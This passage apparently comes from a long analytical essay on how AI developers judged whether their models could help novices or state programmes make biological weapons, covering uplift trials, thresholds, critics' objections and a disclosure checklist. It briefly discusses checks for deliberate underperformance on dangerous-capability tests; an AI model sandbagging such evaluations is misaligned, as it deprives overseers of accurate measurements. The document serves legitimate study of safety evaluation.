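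An invented example shows why partial help can matter. Suppose a job has five stages. A novice working alone has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four and a 2% chance of completing the last, which is the bottleneck. The chance of completing all five is about 0.1%. Now suppose a model raises the chance at each of the first four stages to 90% but gives no help with the bottleneck. The chance of completing all five rises to about 1.3%, roughly ten times as high. Google DeepMind might reasonably say that this is still small and that the bottleneck is keeping the danger low, but a tenfold rise could also be called a "substantial increase". The company's reasoning is safest if the bottleneck stops practically everyone, and the report has no estimate of how many people it stops.

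Google DeepMind tests models at intervals, and if one stays under the alert threshold, it assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level. On this reasoning, tests of Gemini 2.0 had already given it confidence about Gemini 2.5. Likewise, it ran no new biology tests on the updated version of 2.5 Pro that it released in May, because the March version had not set off the biology alert, though it had set off the one for hacking. This is a sensible way to save effort if ability rises smoothly from one model to the next, but it depends heavily on the alert threshold, which Google DeepMind has not published for biology.

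### Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and the larger Claude Opus 4 on the same day in May 2025 and covered both in one report, its *System Card* (2025). The company put Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections and left Sonnet 4 under its ordinary ones. It wrote in the report that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" for biological weapons.

Its report was the most detailed of the three. It described seven tests for the novice threshold and, unlike the other two, gave a warning level for nearly all of them.

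| Test | Anthropic's warning level | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition-planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more is a significant extra risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Expert red-teaming by Deloitte | None fixed | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | Substantially higher risk in parts of the process |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out danger; above 80% indicates it | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
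| VCT | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Design task from SecureBio | Full success in at least one case | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Close to human level on three | Human level or better on three |

Stein-Perlman's main objection was that Anthropic did not say which test results determined its conclusion. Sonnet 4 exceeded the warning level on VCT, but Anthropic set that result aside because older models had exceeded it too. In its report on the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had called its LAB-Bench tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic used them again for Claude 4 without mentioning this.

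The virology tasks are a clearer example. Anthropic had defined three zones: below 50%, above 80%, and a middle zone "requiring additional evaluation". Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both tasks. Anthropic correctly noted that it was below 80%, but only a score below 50% rules a model out. A middle-zone score is weak evidence that a model is "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, which Anthropic's policy required it to show.

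The warning level for the knowledge questions, 27 out of 33, seems too high, and Stein-Perlman called it absurd. A person exactly as good as the experts should do better than them on about half the questions, so another expert would score about 17. Reaching 27 would require a model much better than a specialist, although the test is supposed to represent a novice with the model's help. Anthropic gave the result little weight because human graders marked the answers and their marks varied a lot.

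Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got the same score on the knowledge questions, and both passed the VCT threshold. They differed on the planning trial, the red-teaming and the virology tasks. Anthropic often remarked that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, and the results support this. But Stein-Perlman replied that a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be over the capability threshold. The planning trial came closest to measuring that threshold directly.

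### The trial and its 125% threshold

Anthropic recruited participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, put them in groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources. Other groups could also use Claude with its research tools and extended reasoning, but without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans with a detailed rubric that Anthropic hasn't published.

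The control group averaged 25% (± 13 points), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11), and the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13). Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's to get uplifts of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Dividing the rounded averages gives slightly lower figures. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, including those from the Opus 4 group.

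Ho and Berg pointed out that the upper warning level, a fivefold uplift, would require a score of 125%, because the control group scored 25%. If the highest possible score is 100%, even a group of participants who all wrote perfect plans would show only a fourfold uplift, so no model could reach the warning level. Anthropic's report doesn't give the maximum score. A rubric can allow more than 100%, for instance by awarding extra points, but Anthropic presented the scores as ordinary percentages and didn't say whether they could exceed 100%.

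Anthropic gave an alternative form of the same level, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, and didn't define it. If this is the difference between the two scores, the group with the model would need 25 plus 80, or 105%. Ho and Berg suggested that it might instead be the gain divided by the score with the model:

raw uplift = (score with model − control score) ÷ score with model

This matches the published numbers exactly, because a fivefold uplift always equals 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. On this reading, the group would again need to score 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, the level is unreachable on both readings.

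Anthropic may have chosen the fivefold level before it knew the control group's score, expecting a lower one. A fivefold gain is possible only if the control group scores 20% or less. The level would then be a planning mistake, though somebody should have caught it before publication. It also shows a weakness of expressing uplift as a multiple, since the largest possible multiple falls as the control group's score rises.

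The lower level, 2.8, corresponds to a score of 70%, and it is the level that matters for a rule-out test. Sonnet 4's group scored well below it, at 42%. The Opus 4 group was also below it, at 63%, but Anthropic decided that this was too close to rule out danger. That was more cautious than its published number required, and Anthropic didn't explain how far below 70% a score had to be.

The groups were small enough for chance to affect the result. Anthropic doesn't say what its "give or take" figures mean. If they are 95% margins on the averages, the control group's true average could be as low as 12%, and a score of 42% would then be an uplift of 3.5, above the limit of 2.8. If they describe how much individuals differed, the margin on the average of nine people is about 10 points, so the control average could be as low as 15% and the uplift would be 2.8, right at the limit. These are extreme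 cases, and chance could equally have made the uplift look too large. Still, Sonnet 4's reported uplift of 1.70 is less secure than it looks.

The Sonnet 4 group also used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released version. The company called the results initial and planned more testing, but didn't expect further tests to change the decision.

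Anthropic has a fair defence on some of these points. It took its warning levels from an analysis of real-world risk and applied similar ones to a paper exercise, which is cautious if a model helps more on paper than it would in a laboratory. The company also withholds some thresholds and results as sensitive, but shares its full assessment with outside testers. Ho and Berg accepted that Anthropic may be justified in keeping the rubric secret, but the maximum score seems unlikely to tell an attacker anything useful.

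One reader who replied to Stein-Perlman's article offered a different defence, arguing that developers were right to set high thresholds because the tests leave out the long memory and continuous learning that real projects demand. A model might therefore have to score far above an expert before the result meant anything in practice. But the same reader couldn't see how Anthropic had then managed to tell Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 apart. This is a problem for the defence, because if the tests are that uninformative, they can't show whether Sonnet 4 is dangerous.

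The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, lists Anthropic as the only one that reported such a trial. Critics therefore had no comparable trial from another company to examine, and it is unknown how o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored on Anthropic's.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Stein-Perlman also complained that the published scores were probably too low. His examples came from tests of AI research skills. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks written by METR, Anthropic had reported a score of 0.21 for an older Claude model, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on its version of the test, then recalculated the score as about 0.72 when it counted several attempts instead of one. These examples don't show that anyone underestimated a model's biology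 skills, but they do show that a reported score can be far below what the model can do.

In mid-2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, thought that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 were all "plausibly" above the relevant threshold in their own developer's policy. He guessed the chance was about 35% for a well-elicited o3. His reasons were that these models beat expert virologists on VCT, which he considered perhaps the best available test of the relevant ability, and that no public test ruled the danger out. The closest thing to such a test was Anthropic's planning trial, and nobody had run it on the other two companies' models.

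Greenblatt had doubts even about Anthropic's uplift trial, because the company had not explained why it chose its uplift levels or why a low score would rule out the most worrying kinds of attack. He also wondered whether the participants had learned to use the model well. According to the report, they received no specific guidance on using their tools, so the trial may have measured what an unpractised user gets out of Claude in two days. Greenblatt thought the public information was consistent with Anthropic having picked its thresholds to get the result it wanted, though it is also consistent with honestly chosen thresholds. He still thought Anthropic had done the best job of the three companies.

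The 35% figure for o3 is one person's judgment. Greenblatt acknowledged that he isn't an expert in some of the relevant fields and that much of his understanding was second-hand. He also thought the models, including o3, were more likely to be below the threshold than above it.

How a company should respond to a 35% chance that its model is over the threshold depends on its policy. OpenAI asks whether a model has reached the High level, and somebody who agreed with Greenblatt could honestly answer "probably not". Anthropic's policy at the time put the burden of proof on the company, and a one-in-three chance of being over the threshold would clearly not meet it. Greenblatt gave no separate figure for Sonnet 4, so it is unclear how far he thought Anthropic had fallen short of its own standard.

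He wanted the companies to state their uncertainty specifically, preferably as a number. He also wanted them to hire outside experts with no conflict of interest to audit the decision and publish their own view of it, including how sure they were. Otherwise, the companies could publish far more about the tests behind their verdicts, but he understood that they feared giving away dangerous information. That risk is the main argument for auditors, who can read the sensitive material without publishing it.

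Greenblatt went further, saying that if a company wasn't ready to add safeguards but still believed the model was worth releasing, it should publicly acknowledge how many deaths it expected and why it was going ahead. One reader replied that no legal department would approve such a statement. Another thought publicizing a model's dangerous abilities might encourage people to try them, and suggested that companies report to a third party, which would decide what to make public. Neither objection counts against the audit, which seems the most practical of his proposals.

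### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

The companies' position changed quickly, first with Opus 4 in May 2025. In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level (Fortune, 2025). He was less worried about new kinds of weapon than about novices copying what experts already knew how to make. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), he set a standard of "near perfection" for the safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes plans for laboratory studies of novices doing harmless substitute tasks, but the company was putting protections in place without waiting for the results.

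OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent in July and to the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August. Google DeepMind changed its approach on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel. Stein-Perlman wrote about the change later that month in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He explained that a developer can show either that a model lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe in spite of them. Until May the companies had relied on the first argument, but by August all three, along with Elon Musk's company xAI, relied on the second for their strongest models.

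This gives the critics some support, but it doesn't prove that they were right about the spring models. The new models were more capable, and OpenAI had predicted in April that its models would soon cross the threshold. All three companies also described the step as precautionary. They treated the new models as dangerous because they couldn't rule out that they were, which doesn't show that the models were dangerous and shows even less about the weaker ones released earlier.

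It is better evidence that by August OpenAI had stopped treating a lack of proof as a reason to leave safeguards off, which is close to what Stein-Perlman and Greenblatt had asked for. In April, OpenAI had no proof that o3 could help novices, and it rated the model below High. In August, it acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" about GPT-5 either, but it applied the safeguards anyway. GPT-5's better test results may explain part of the difference.

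Google DeepMind reached different verdicts on two models that it described in the same words. In the spring, it concluded from the specialists' open-ended questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro "did not consistently or completely enable progress" through every bottleneck, and so was under the threshold. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) has the same sentence about the new model, but the company concluded that this model had reached the alert threshold and that more study was needed to decide whether it had reached the critical level.

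Deep Think scored higher on the multiple-choice tests, but the company's main reason for changing its verdict was an assessment by 15 experts, eight of its own and seven from outside. They tested the model on specific attack scenarios, then estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. The company had reported no such assessment for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change in verdict came from a stronger model and how much from a better test. Having the same 15 people assess the older model would have helped.

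The reply that the new models were stronger doesn't apply to Anthropic, because it released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together and ran the same tests on both. Ho and Berg thought the company was largely justified in activating ASL-3 for Opus 4, since the evidence made the danger plausible, though it didn't establish it. The published results aren't enough to determine whether the same reasoning should have covered Sonnet 4, which scored in the middle zone and whose trial used an earlier snapshot. In August, Stein-Perlman said the companies had claimed the previous generation of models lacked dangerous abilities and "certainly didn't show that".

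The label made less difference to o3 than to Sonnet 4, because OpenAI had put what it called significant mitigations on o3 even though its policy did not require them. Anthropic's new protections covered only Opus 4, so anyone whom the filters blocked there could try Sonnet 4 instead. Anthropic (2025) later described these protections as narrowly focused on particular weapons-related tasks.

Once a company assumes that its model may be dangerous, readers need to know whether its filters catch dangerous answers and whether the model could be stolen, since the filters would not protect a stolen copy. Anthropic reported that when it reran the biology requests from its general safety test on Opus 4 with the new protections on, the filters blocked every harmful answer. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters were robust,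 though not a complete case. The Deep Think report lists filters, monitoring and account bans but gives no success rates, and Google DeepMind did not publish the internal safety case on which it based the release.

He was less satisfied with the protection against theft. RAND, a research institute, has a five-level scale for the security of AI models, and he thought level three was appropriate for models this capable. Google DeepMind reported level two, which its own policy recommends for its novice threshold. OpenAI wrote that it had sufficiently reduced the risk but gave no substantive details. Anthropic claimed protection against most attackers, including organised criminals, but its standard left out insiders who have, or can ask for, access to the systems that run the model. The company had added that exception shortly before it had to meet the standard.

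## Claims about help for experts and state programmes

By late 2025 all three companies were protecting their strongest models as if they could help novices, and the dispute shifted to the upper threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic now had to argue that their models stayed below it, and they returned to the older argument that the models lacked dangerous abilities. In its *Risk Report* (2026), a February assessment of all its models together, Anthropic explained that its filters targeted known weapons and did not cover everything a team designing a new one might ask. Its low risk rating for new weapons therefore depended on the models being too weak to help such a team.

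### What changes when the user is an expert

The usual comparison of a model with a specialist is much less useful when the user is also a specialist. A programme with its own specialists already has the average specialist's knowledge, so the relevant measure is what the model adds to it.

If a programme needs six kinds of specialist and employs four, a model that outscores most experts in those four fields but is poor in the other two would save time without enabling the programme to finish. A model that is only competent in all six fields would supply the missing two. A benchmark that averages across the fields could easily rank the first model higher, although the second is more dangerous.

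New weapons are also harder to test for than known ones. Graders can check a plan for a known agent against an established procedure, but no such procedure exists for a new weapon, and writing one would create the hazard the test is meant to detect. Anthropic has therefore used SecureBio's "creative biology" questions, which ask about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. PhD biologists scored 14% on a subset of them and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52%. Anthropic treated this as a weak signal because nobody knows what score would indicate danger. It also warned that a model could cross a threshold unnoticed through a series of small gains.

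A state programme has laboratories, staff and years to work, while participants in a typical trial have a few days and a computer. The programme may also be able to steal a model. Anthropic, which had removed some biology from its training data to make its models less dangerous, acknowledged that a sophisticated group with a stolen copy might undo this with further training.

The threshold is hard to measure. In *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blogger quotes the part of Anthropic's definition at the time that described raising a "second-tier" state bioweapons programme to the sophistication and success of a "first-tier" one. The blogger points out that a model could help a state significantly and still be below the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a broader description that also included substantially accelerating existing work or dramatically reducing technical barriers.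 Both versions are hard to test because outsiders know little about how well secret programmes perform, so a trial can't use one as its control group.

### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and concluded that it had not reached CBRN-4, the company's upper threshold at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, called the choice to stay at ASL-3 "a non-trivial decision" in *Claude Opus 4.5*.

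The main evidence was a trial designed by Deloitte. People with PhD-level expertise had four days to write a step-by-step laboratory procedure for a difficult virology task, some with only the internet and some with Claude as well. Graders scored each procedure and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures it contained. A critical failure is an error that would probably ruin the work by itself.

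Before the trial, Anthropic chose two results that would count as an important signal of rising ability: an uplift of more than two, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures (a quarter of the maximum) in the group with Claude. A low failure count is a warning because it means the model helped the experts avoid mistakes.

The group with Claude averaged a score of 66.8%, an uplift of 1.97, and 5.8 critical failures. Dividing the score by the uplift puts the control group at about 34%, so the group with Claude needed about 68% to reach an uplift of two and fell short by roughly one percentage point. The uplift would have been about two if the control group had scored half a percentage point lower. The failure count was further from its threshold, but it had fallen from 9.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 8.4 with Claude Opus 4.

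The other tests were less reassuring. On basic data analysis in biology, Opus 4.5 scored 73%, against 62% for human experts. It exceeded the lower warning level on three of six computational tasks written with the company Faculty. One biosecurity expert questioned the model for two days and found that, unlike earlier models, it produced some creative and credible ideas for enhanced threats. Anthropic called this "a preliminary early warning sign".

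When the report came out, Greenblatt thought the biology verdict depended mostly on the text-based trial, that the score was extremely close to the threshold, and that it was unclear how much confidence the trial deserved. He still agreed with Anthropic that the model was very likely below CBRN-4. His confidence came largely from outside the biology section, including METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete and an assumption that Opus 4.5 was a modest step up from earlier models. He would have been much less sure from the report alone.

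One reader questioned that assumption, saying that Anthropic seemed to have acquired hardware that let it do far more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a model of this size. Opus 4.5 might therefore have been a bigger step than its name suggested. The reader was guessing about the hardware, but the reply shows how much of the case for safety depended on facts about training that the company doesn't publish.

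Anthropic said in its defence that its warning levels were deliberately cautious. Even the group with Claude averaged almost six errors, any of which would probably have ruined the procedure, and a good written procedure may not lead to success in a laboratory. This argument applies more to novices than to a state programme, whose specialists could test a flawed draft and correct it over several months. Greenblatt said a company could reasonably state openly that good testing was too hard and that it was making its best guess. For biology, he repeated his call for an outside review.

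### How Anthropic's warning level changed

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and again concluded that the model was below CBRN-4. It wrote that its automated tests for the upper threshold were now largely saturated and that it had relied mainly on human trials and expert red-teaming. It also changed the warning level for the virology trial from 4.5 critical failures (25% of the maximum) to 1.8 (10%). Anthropic didn't mention the other warning sign, an uplift of more than two, in the new passage.

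| Model used by the experts | Days allowed | Average score | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 50% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, as reported in November 2025 | 4 | 67% | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, as reported in February 2026 | 4 | 61% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 52% | 6.6 |

Opus 4.6 did not reach either the old warning level or the new one, so the change did not affect its result. After consulting experts, Anthropic said it thought 1.8 better represented the obstacles people meet when they turn a written procedure into physical work. That is plausible, since it had already said that one critical failure would probably be enough to make a procedure fail. But it made the change just after a model had come within 1.3 failures of the old level, and the new level lets a model help a good deal more before triggering a warning.

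In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, and again found that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. *Section 2*, an online summary of that report, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures in the same trial. That average would have triggered the old warning but was well short of the new one. No participant produced a complete procedure. More than a dozen experts who questioned the model rated its help at a median of two out of four, and said it saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights.

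The published figures are also hard to follow. Anthropic lowered the score for Opus 4.5 from 67% to 61% between its two reports, and the passage on the trial gives no reason. If the control group's score stayed the same, the uplift would have been about 1.8 instead of 1.97, and the model would have been further from the threshold than first reported. The February *Risk Report* gave Opus 4.6 a figure of 5.6 critical failures, which was Opus 4.5's figure in the other document. This was probably a copying error, and neither number would have triggered a warning, but readers have to work that out themselves.

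Anthropic also ran a creativity trial with Opus 4.6. Twenty molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological methods. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without. Anthropic had decided in advance that it would need to see both a significant difference between the groups and full success by at least some participants. It was reassured because no plan was "broadly judged by experts as highly creative or likely to succeed".

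Mowshowitz reviewed the report in *Claude Opus 4.6* and remarked that some people would call doubled performance "substantial uplift", which is close to the wording of the threshold. The graders also disagreed with one another, and Anthropic acknowledged in its *Risk Report* that some experts found some plans concerning, although no plan concerned them all. Greenblatt had made a similar complaint about the staff survey that Anthropic used for a different threshold, the automation of AI research. He wrote that if a quarter of those surveyed thought a model had crossed the threshold, that would be a lot of evidence for a substantial chance that it had.

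Mowshowitz found it suspicious that Opus 4.6 did no better than Opus 4.5 in the trials even though its scores on harmless biology had risen, for example from 52% to 60% on the creative questions. One reason may be that the experts had three days with the new model instead of four. Another may be that Anthropic removed training data, though it is unclear how much the two models differed in this respect. Anthropic checked for deliberate underperformance by having another model grade 1,000 test transcripts, and found no explicit case. It also found two weapons-related tests on which some later versions of Opus 4.6 did worse than earlier ones, and had no clear explanation.

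He agreed that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but objected that its description of how a state might use a model was "still preliminary". He thought leaving it preliminary was unacceptable, and close to a violation of the company's policy, when the model was already so near the threshold. The *Risk Report* supports his complaint, since Anthropic wrote there that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most. The company rated the danger from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

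### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next company-wide assessment on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. By then it had narrowed its threshold for novel weapons. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The newer one covers models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering no others. A model that makes a team's existing specialists faster or less prone to error could meet the February threshold but not the new one. The virology trial mostly measures that kind of help.

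Several writers reported that Anthropic had downgraded its February verdict, which rated the risk from known biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The downgrade does not affect the upper threshold. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, explained that the verdict changed because the biological filters had not run on the platforms through which contractors gave feedback on Claude from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

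Anthropic then used another of its models to search the contractors' messages for harmful biology, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. According to Constantin, all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also traced the downgrade to this gap and classed it under non-novel weapons. In a separate change, Anthropic's report raised the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". The rating for novel weapons remained "low", as it had been since February.

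The August correction was about a failed safeguard, and it doesn't show that Anthropic had underestimated what its models could do. The failure may matter less for state programmes than for amateurs, although a hostile state could presumably have placed someone among the contractors. Mowshowitz was more worried that other gaps of the same kind might exist.

Anthropic also estimated how likely a catastrophe from a novel weapon was. According to Mowshowitz, it gave a 1–10% chance that a given state or group attempts such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a successful weapon is used. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimate was between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten actors.

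Mowshowitz thought several of these numbers were too low. He argued that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, and that accidental release was more likely than the estimate implied. He also thought a single conversation could matter a great deal if a group lacked only one piece of knowledge, whereas Anthropic was mainly concerned about sustained use. But he accepted an overall rating of "low" for now.

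Evidence that state programmes are interested in using AI models came a month later. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covered misuse, including biological misuse, that the company had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, read it before publication and told The New York Times that it contained "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). The biological cases involved models below the Mythos class. They show that such users exist, which makes the first step in Anthropic's chain look more likely, but they don't show how much the models helped.

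### Claude Mythos 5.1

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, is the most focused outside review of a verdict on the upper threshold. Anthropic had concluded that this model, a successor to Mythos Preview, couldn't replace the specialists a well-resourced team would need. The reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but they thought the verdict relied too heavily on a few people's opinions. Anthropic's main evidence was that experts found the model weak in strategic judgement, original ideas and awareness of its own errors. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

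The reviewers also doubted whether one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, had brought out the model's full ability. People could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the units of text by which companies price a model's work. The reviewers valued the tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that people had two to ten times more resources than the model. Their figures give a ratio between six and 15, although counting the model's computer hardware would lower it. Anthropic could settle the question by showing whether the score rises with a larger budget.

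The reviewers also complained that Anthropic had let outsiders assess a near-final version of the model for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour, but had disclosed no such assessment for biology. They thought the verdict was right this time, but that the same amount of testing would not be enough for stronger models.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the introduction to its report on GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI said that the models did not reach Critical, its upper threshold, in cybersecurity. For biology, it said there only that it was treating them as High. OpenAI's release of the models implies that it also thought they were below Critical in biology, because it would have to halt development of a model at that level.

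OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2, released in November, matched the wording of the threshold more closely. Turner describes one in which the model, named Astra, had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work. It designed experiments on three harmless organisms, operated the instruments and recovered from mistakes without further guidance. This corresponds to the part of the threshold about doing the job without a human, but OpenAI had not yet decided what score would be worrying. Another test, EUREKA-Bench, separately measures the accuracy and novelty of methods the model invents for prediction problems in biology.

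To test the part of the threshold about new threats, OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to seek dangerous ideas from a version of the model without its usual restrictions. The experts concluded that the model "shows weakness" and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. But they were instructed to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialised knowledge might in the early stages of a search. The Critical threshold describes a specialist who already has a promising idea, and such a person would ask much more pointed questions. The result is better evidence about amateurs looking for ideas than about experts.

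Turner called the new tests interesting and quoted the experts' conclusion, but he didn't assess whether the results justified OpenAI's verdict.

Google DeepMind makes no equivalent claim in its reports on Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, because its policy has no upper threshold for biology to test against. A Gemini model could still help a well-funded state programme, and the policy would not require Google DeepMind to report how much.

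### Who has seen the unpublished evidence

Some outsiders have seen more than the public reports contain. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for a week each to see whether they could give biologists accurate procedures and useful ideas. Anthropic described both exercises but published no findings. Mowshowitz pointed out that readers have to assume CAISI found nothing that should have changed the verdict. OpenAI's two pandemic experts wrote an internal report, but the public has seen only its overall conclusion. Weber saw Anthropic's account of misuse before it was published, but that is a different kind of evidence from test results.

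Contractors have also seen confidential material. Deloitte designed the virology trial and its marking scheme, and SecureBio wrote several of the tests. Their involvement improves the tests, but a firm that helps build a test isn't an independent judge of the conclusion a company draws from it.

The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 wanted an assessor to have all the unpublished data behind a verdict, ask the company follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cited a SecureBio report on a recent Anthropic risk report as a description of how this could work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, could have requested an external review of the August report. Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so and said he would ask for one next time.

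METR has already done this kind of work on the automation of research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of the February *Risk Report* and did not cover biology. For that review, METR staff read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions.

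In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. None of the four specialises in biosecurity, and it is unclear whether any of them will examine the biology evidence.

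## Scoring three reports against a reporting checklist

Outside readers repeatedly found facts missing from these reports. Righetti had no expert score to compare with o1-preview's 69.1% on tacit knowledge, and Stein-Perlman could not tell which results would have changed a company's verdict. Two months after Stein-Perlman's review, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned complaints of this kind into a checklist of 28 details that developers should publish about the benchmarks they use to test for chemical and biological danger. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports".

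That October, three of the eight authors used the checklist to grade the reports behind the spring's disputed verdicts: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*).

### What the checklist covers

The checklist began as a list Righetti had written for analysing companies' reports on CBRN tests. The three lead authors extended it separately, merged their drafts and sent the result to 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and the AI companies. Five people then tried a near-final version on two model reports, and the authors clarified the wording afterwards. As a precedent, they cited medicine's CONSORT guidelines, which set out what researchers should disclose about a clinical trial.

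The criteria fall into six groups.

| Group | What the developer should disclose | Criteria | Most that can apply to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would rule it in or out, an example question | 3 | 3 |
| Construction and marking | Number and type of questions, who wrote the answers, how marking worked | 9 | 6 |
| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and number of attempts | 3 | 3 |
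| Model performance | Typical and best scores, margins of error, results under other conditions | 3 | 3 |
| Baseline | How people scored and under what conditions, or why there is no human score | 5 | 3 |
| Interpretation | The verdict, what would have changed it, expected gains, time for review, internal disagreement | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 28 | 23 |

Each criterion has a minimum and a full requirement. For a human baseline, the minimum is a summary of people's scores. The full requirement adds a margin of error and a note of any important difference between the test people took and the one the model took. A report earns one point for meeting the full requirement, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. A report can therefore score zero on a criterion even if the developer published some of the required information.

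McCaslin and colleagues think a report that falls short on any criterion doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests. The Claude 4 report has six sets of benchmark tests that the checklist covers. If 18 criteria apply to each set and the five on interpretation apply once, Anthropic would have had to supply up to 113 separate details. Companies write these reports under commercial pressure, so it is fair to worry that this standard is too demanding. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many of the details take only a few sentences and that a developer can describe its usual methods once for all tests. They also supply a three-page template.

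Developers get credit only for what they put in the model report itself, because a reader should be able to find the evidence in one place. A developer that leaves out an expert score gets no credit for it, even if the benchmark's creators have published one.

The grades measure only disclosure, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using them to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could get full marks for a bad test by describing it perfectly. For example, STREAM gives credit for publishing a warning level, even one as odd as the 27 out of 33 that Anthropic set for its knowledge questions. But Stein-Perlman could call that level absurd only because Anthropic had published it. A low grade can accompany a correct verdict, but it means that an outsider has little to check the verdict against.

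### How Reed and colleagues did the scoring

Reed and colleagues graded one report from each of three companies that had publicly promised to test for chemical and biological risk. They left out some other companies because those had published no report on their flagship models or had written too little about biology to grade. The scores therefore cover companies that were among the more open in the industry in spring 2025.

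For most tests, two of the three authors graded separately, noting the passage behind each judgement and a short reason for it. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and in a few cases by majority vote. They sent the draft grades to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalizing them. The Gemini report had only one initial grader because time was short, although all three authors later discussed it in detail. A lone reader is more likely to overlook something, so Google DeepMind's scores are a little less reliable than the others.

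Under STREAM, developers who use human graders should report the graders' overall rate of agreement, but the paper doesn't give one for its own analysts. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades, but they published a spreadsheet of the grades and the reasons for them, so a sceptic can regrade any item.

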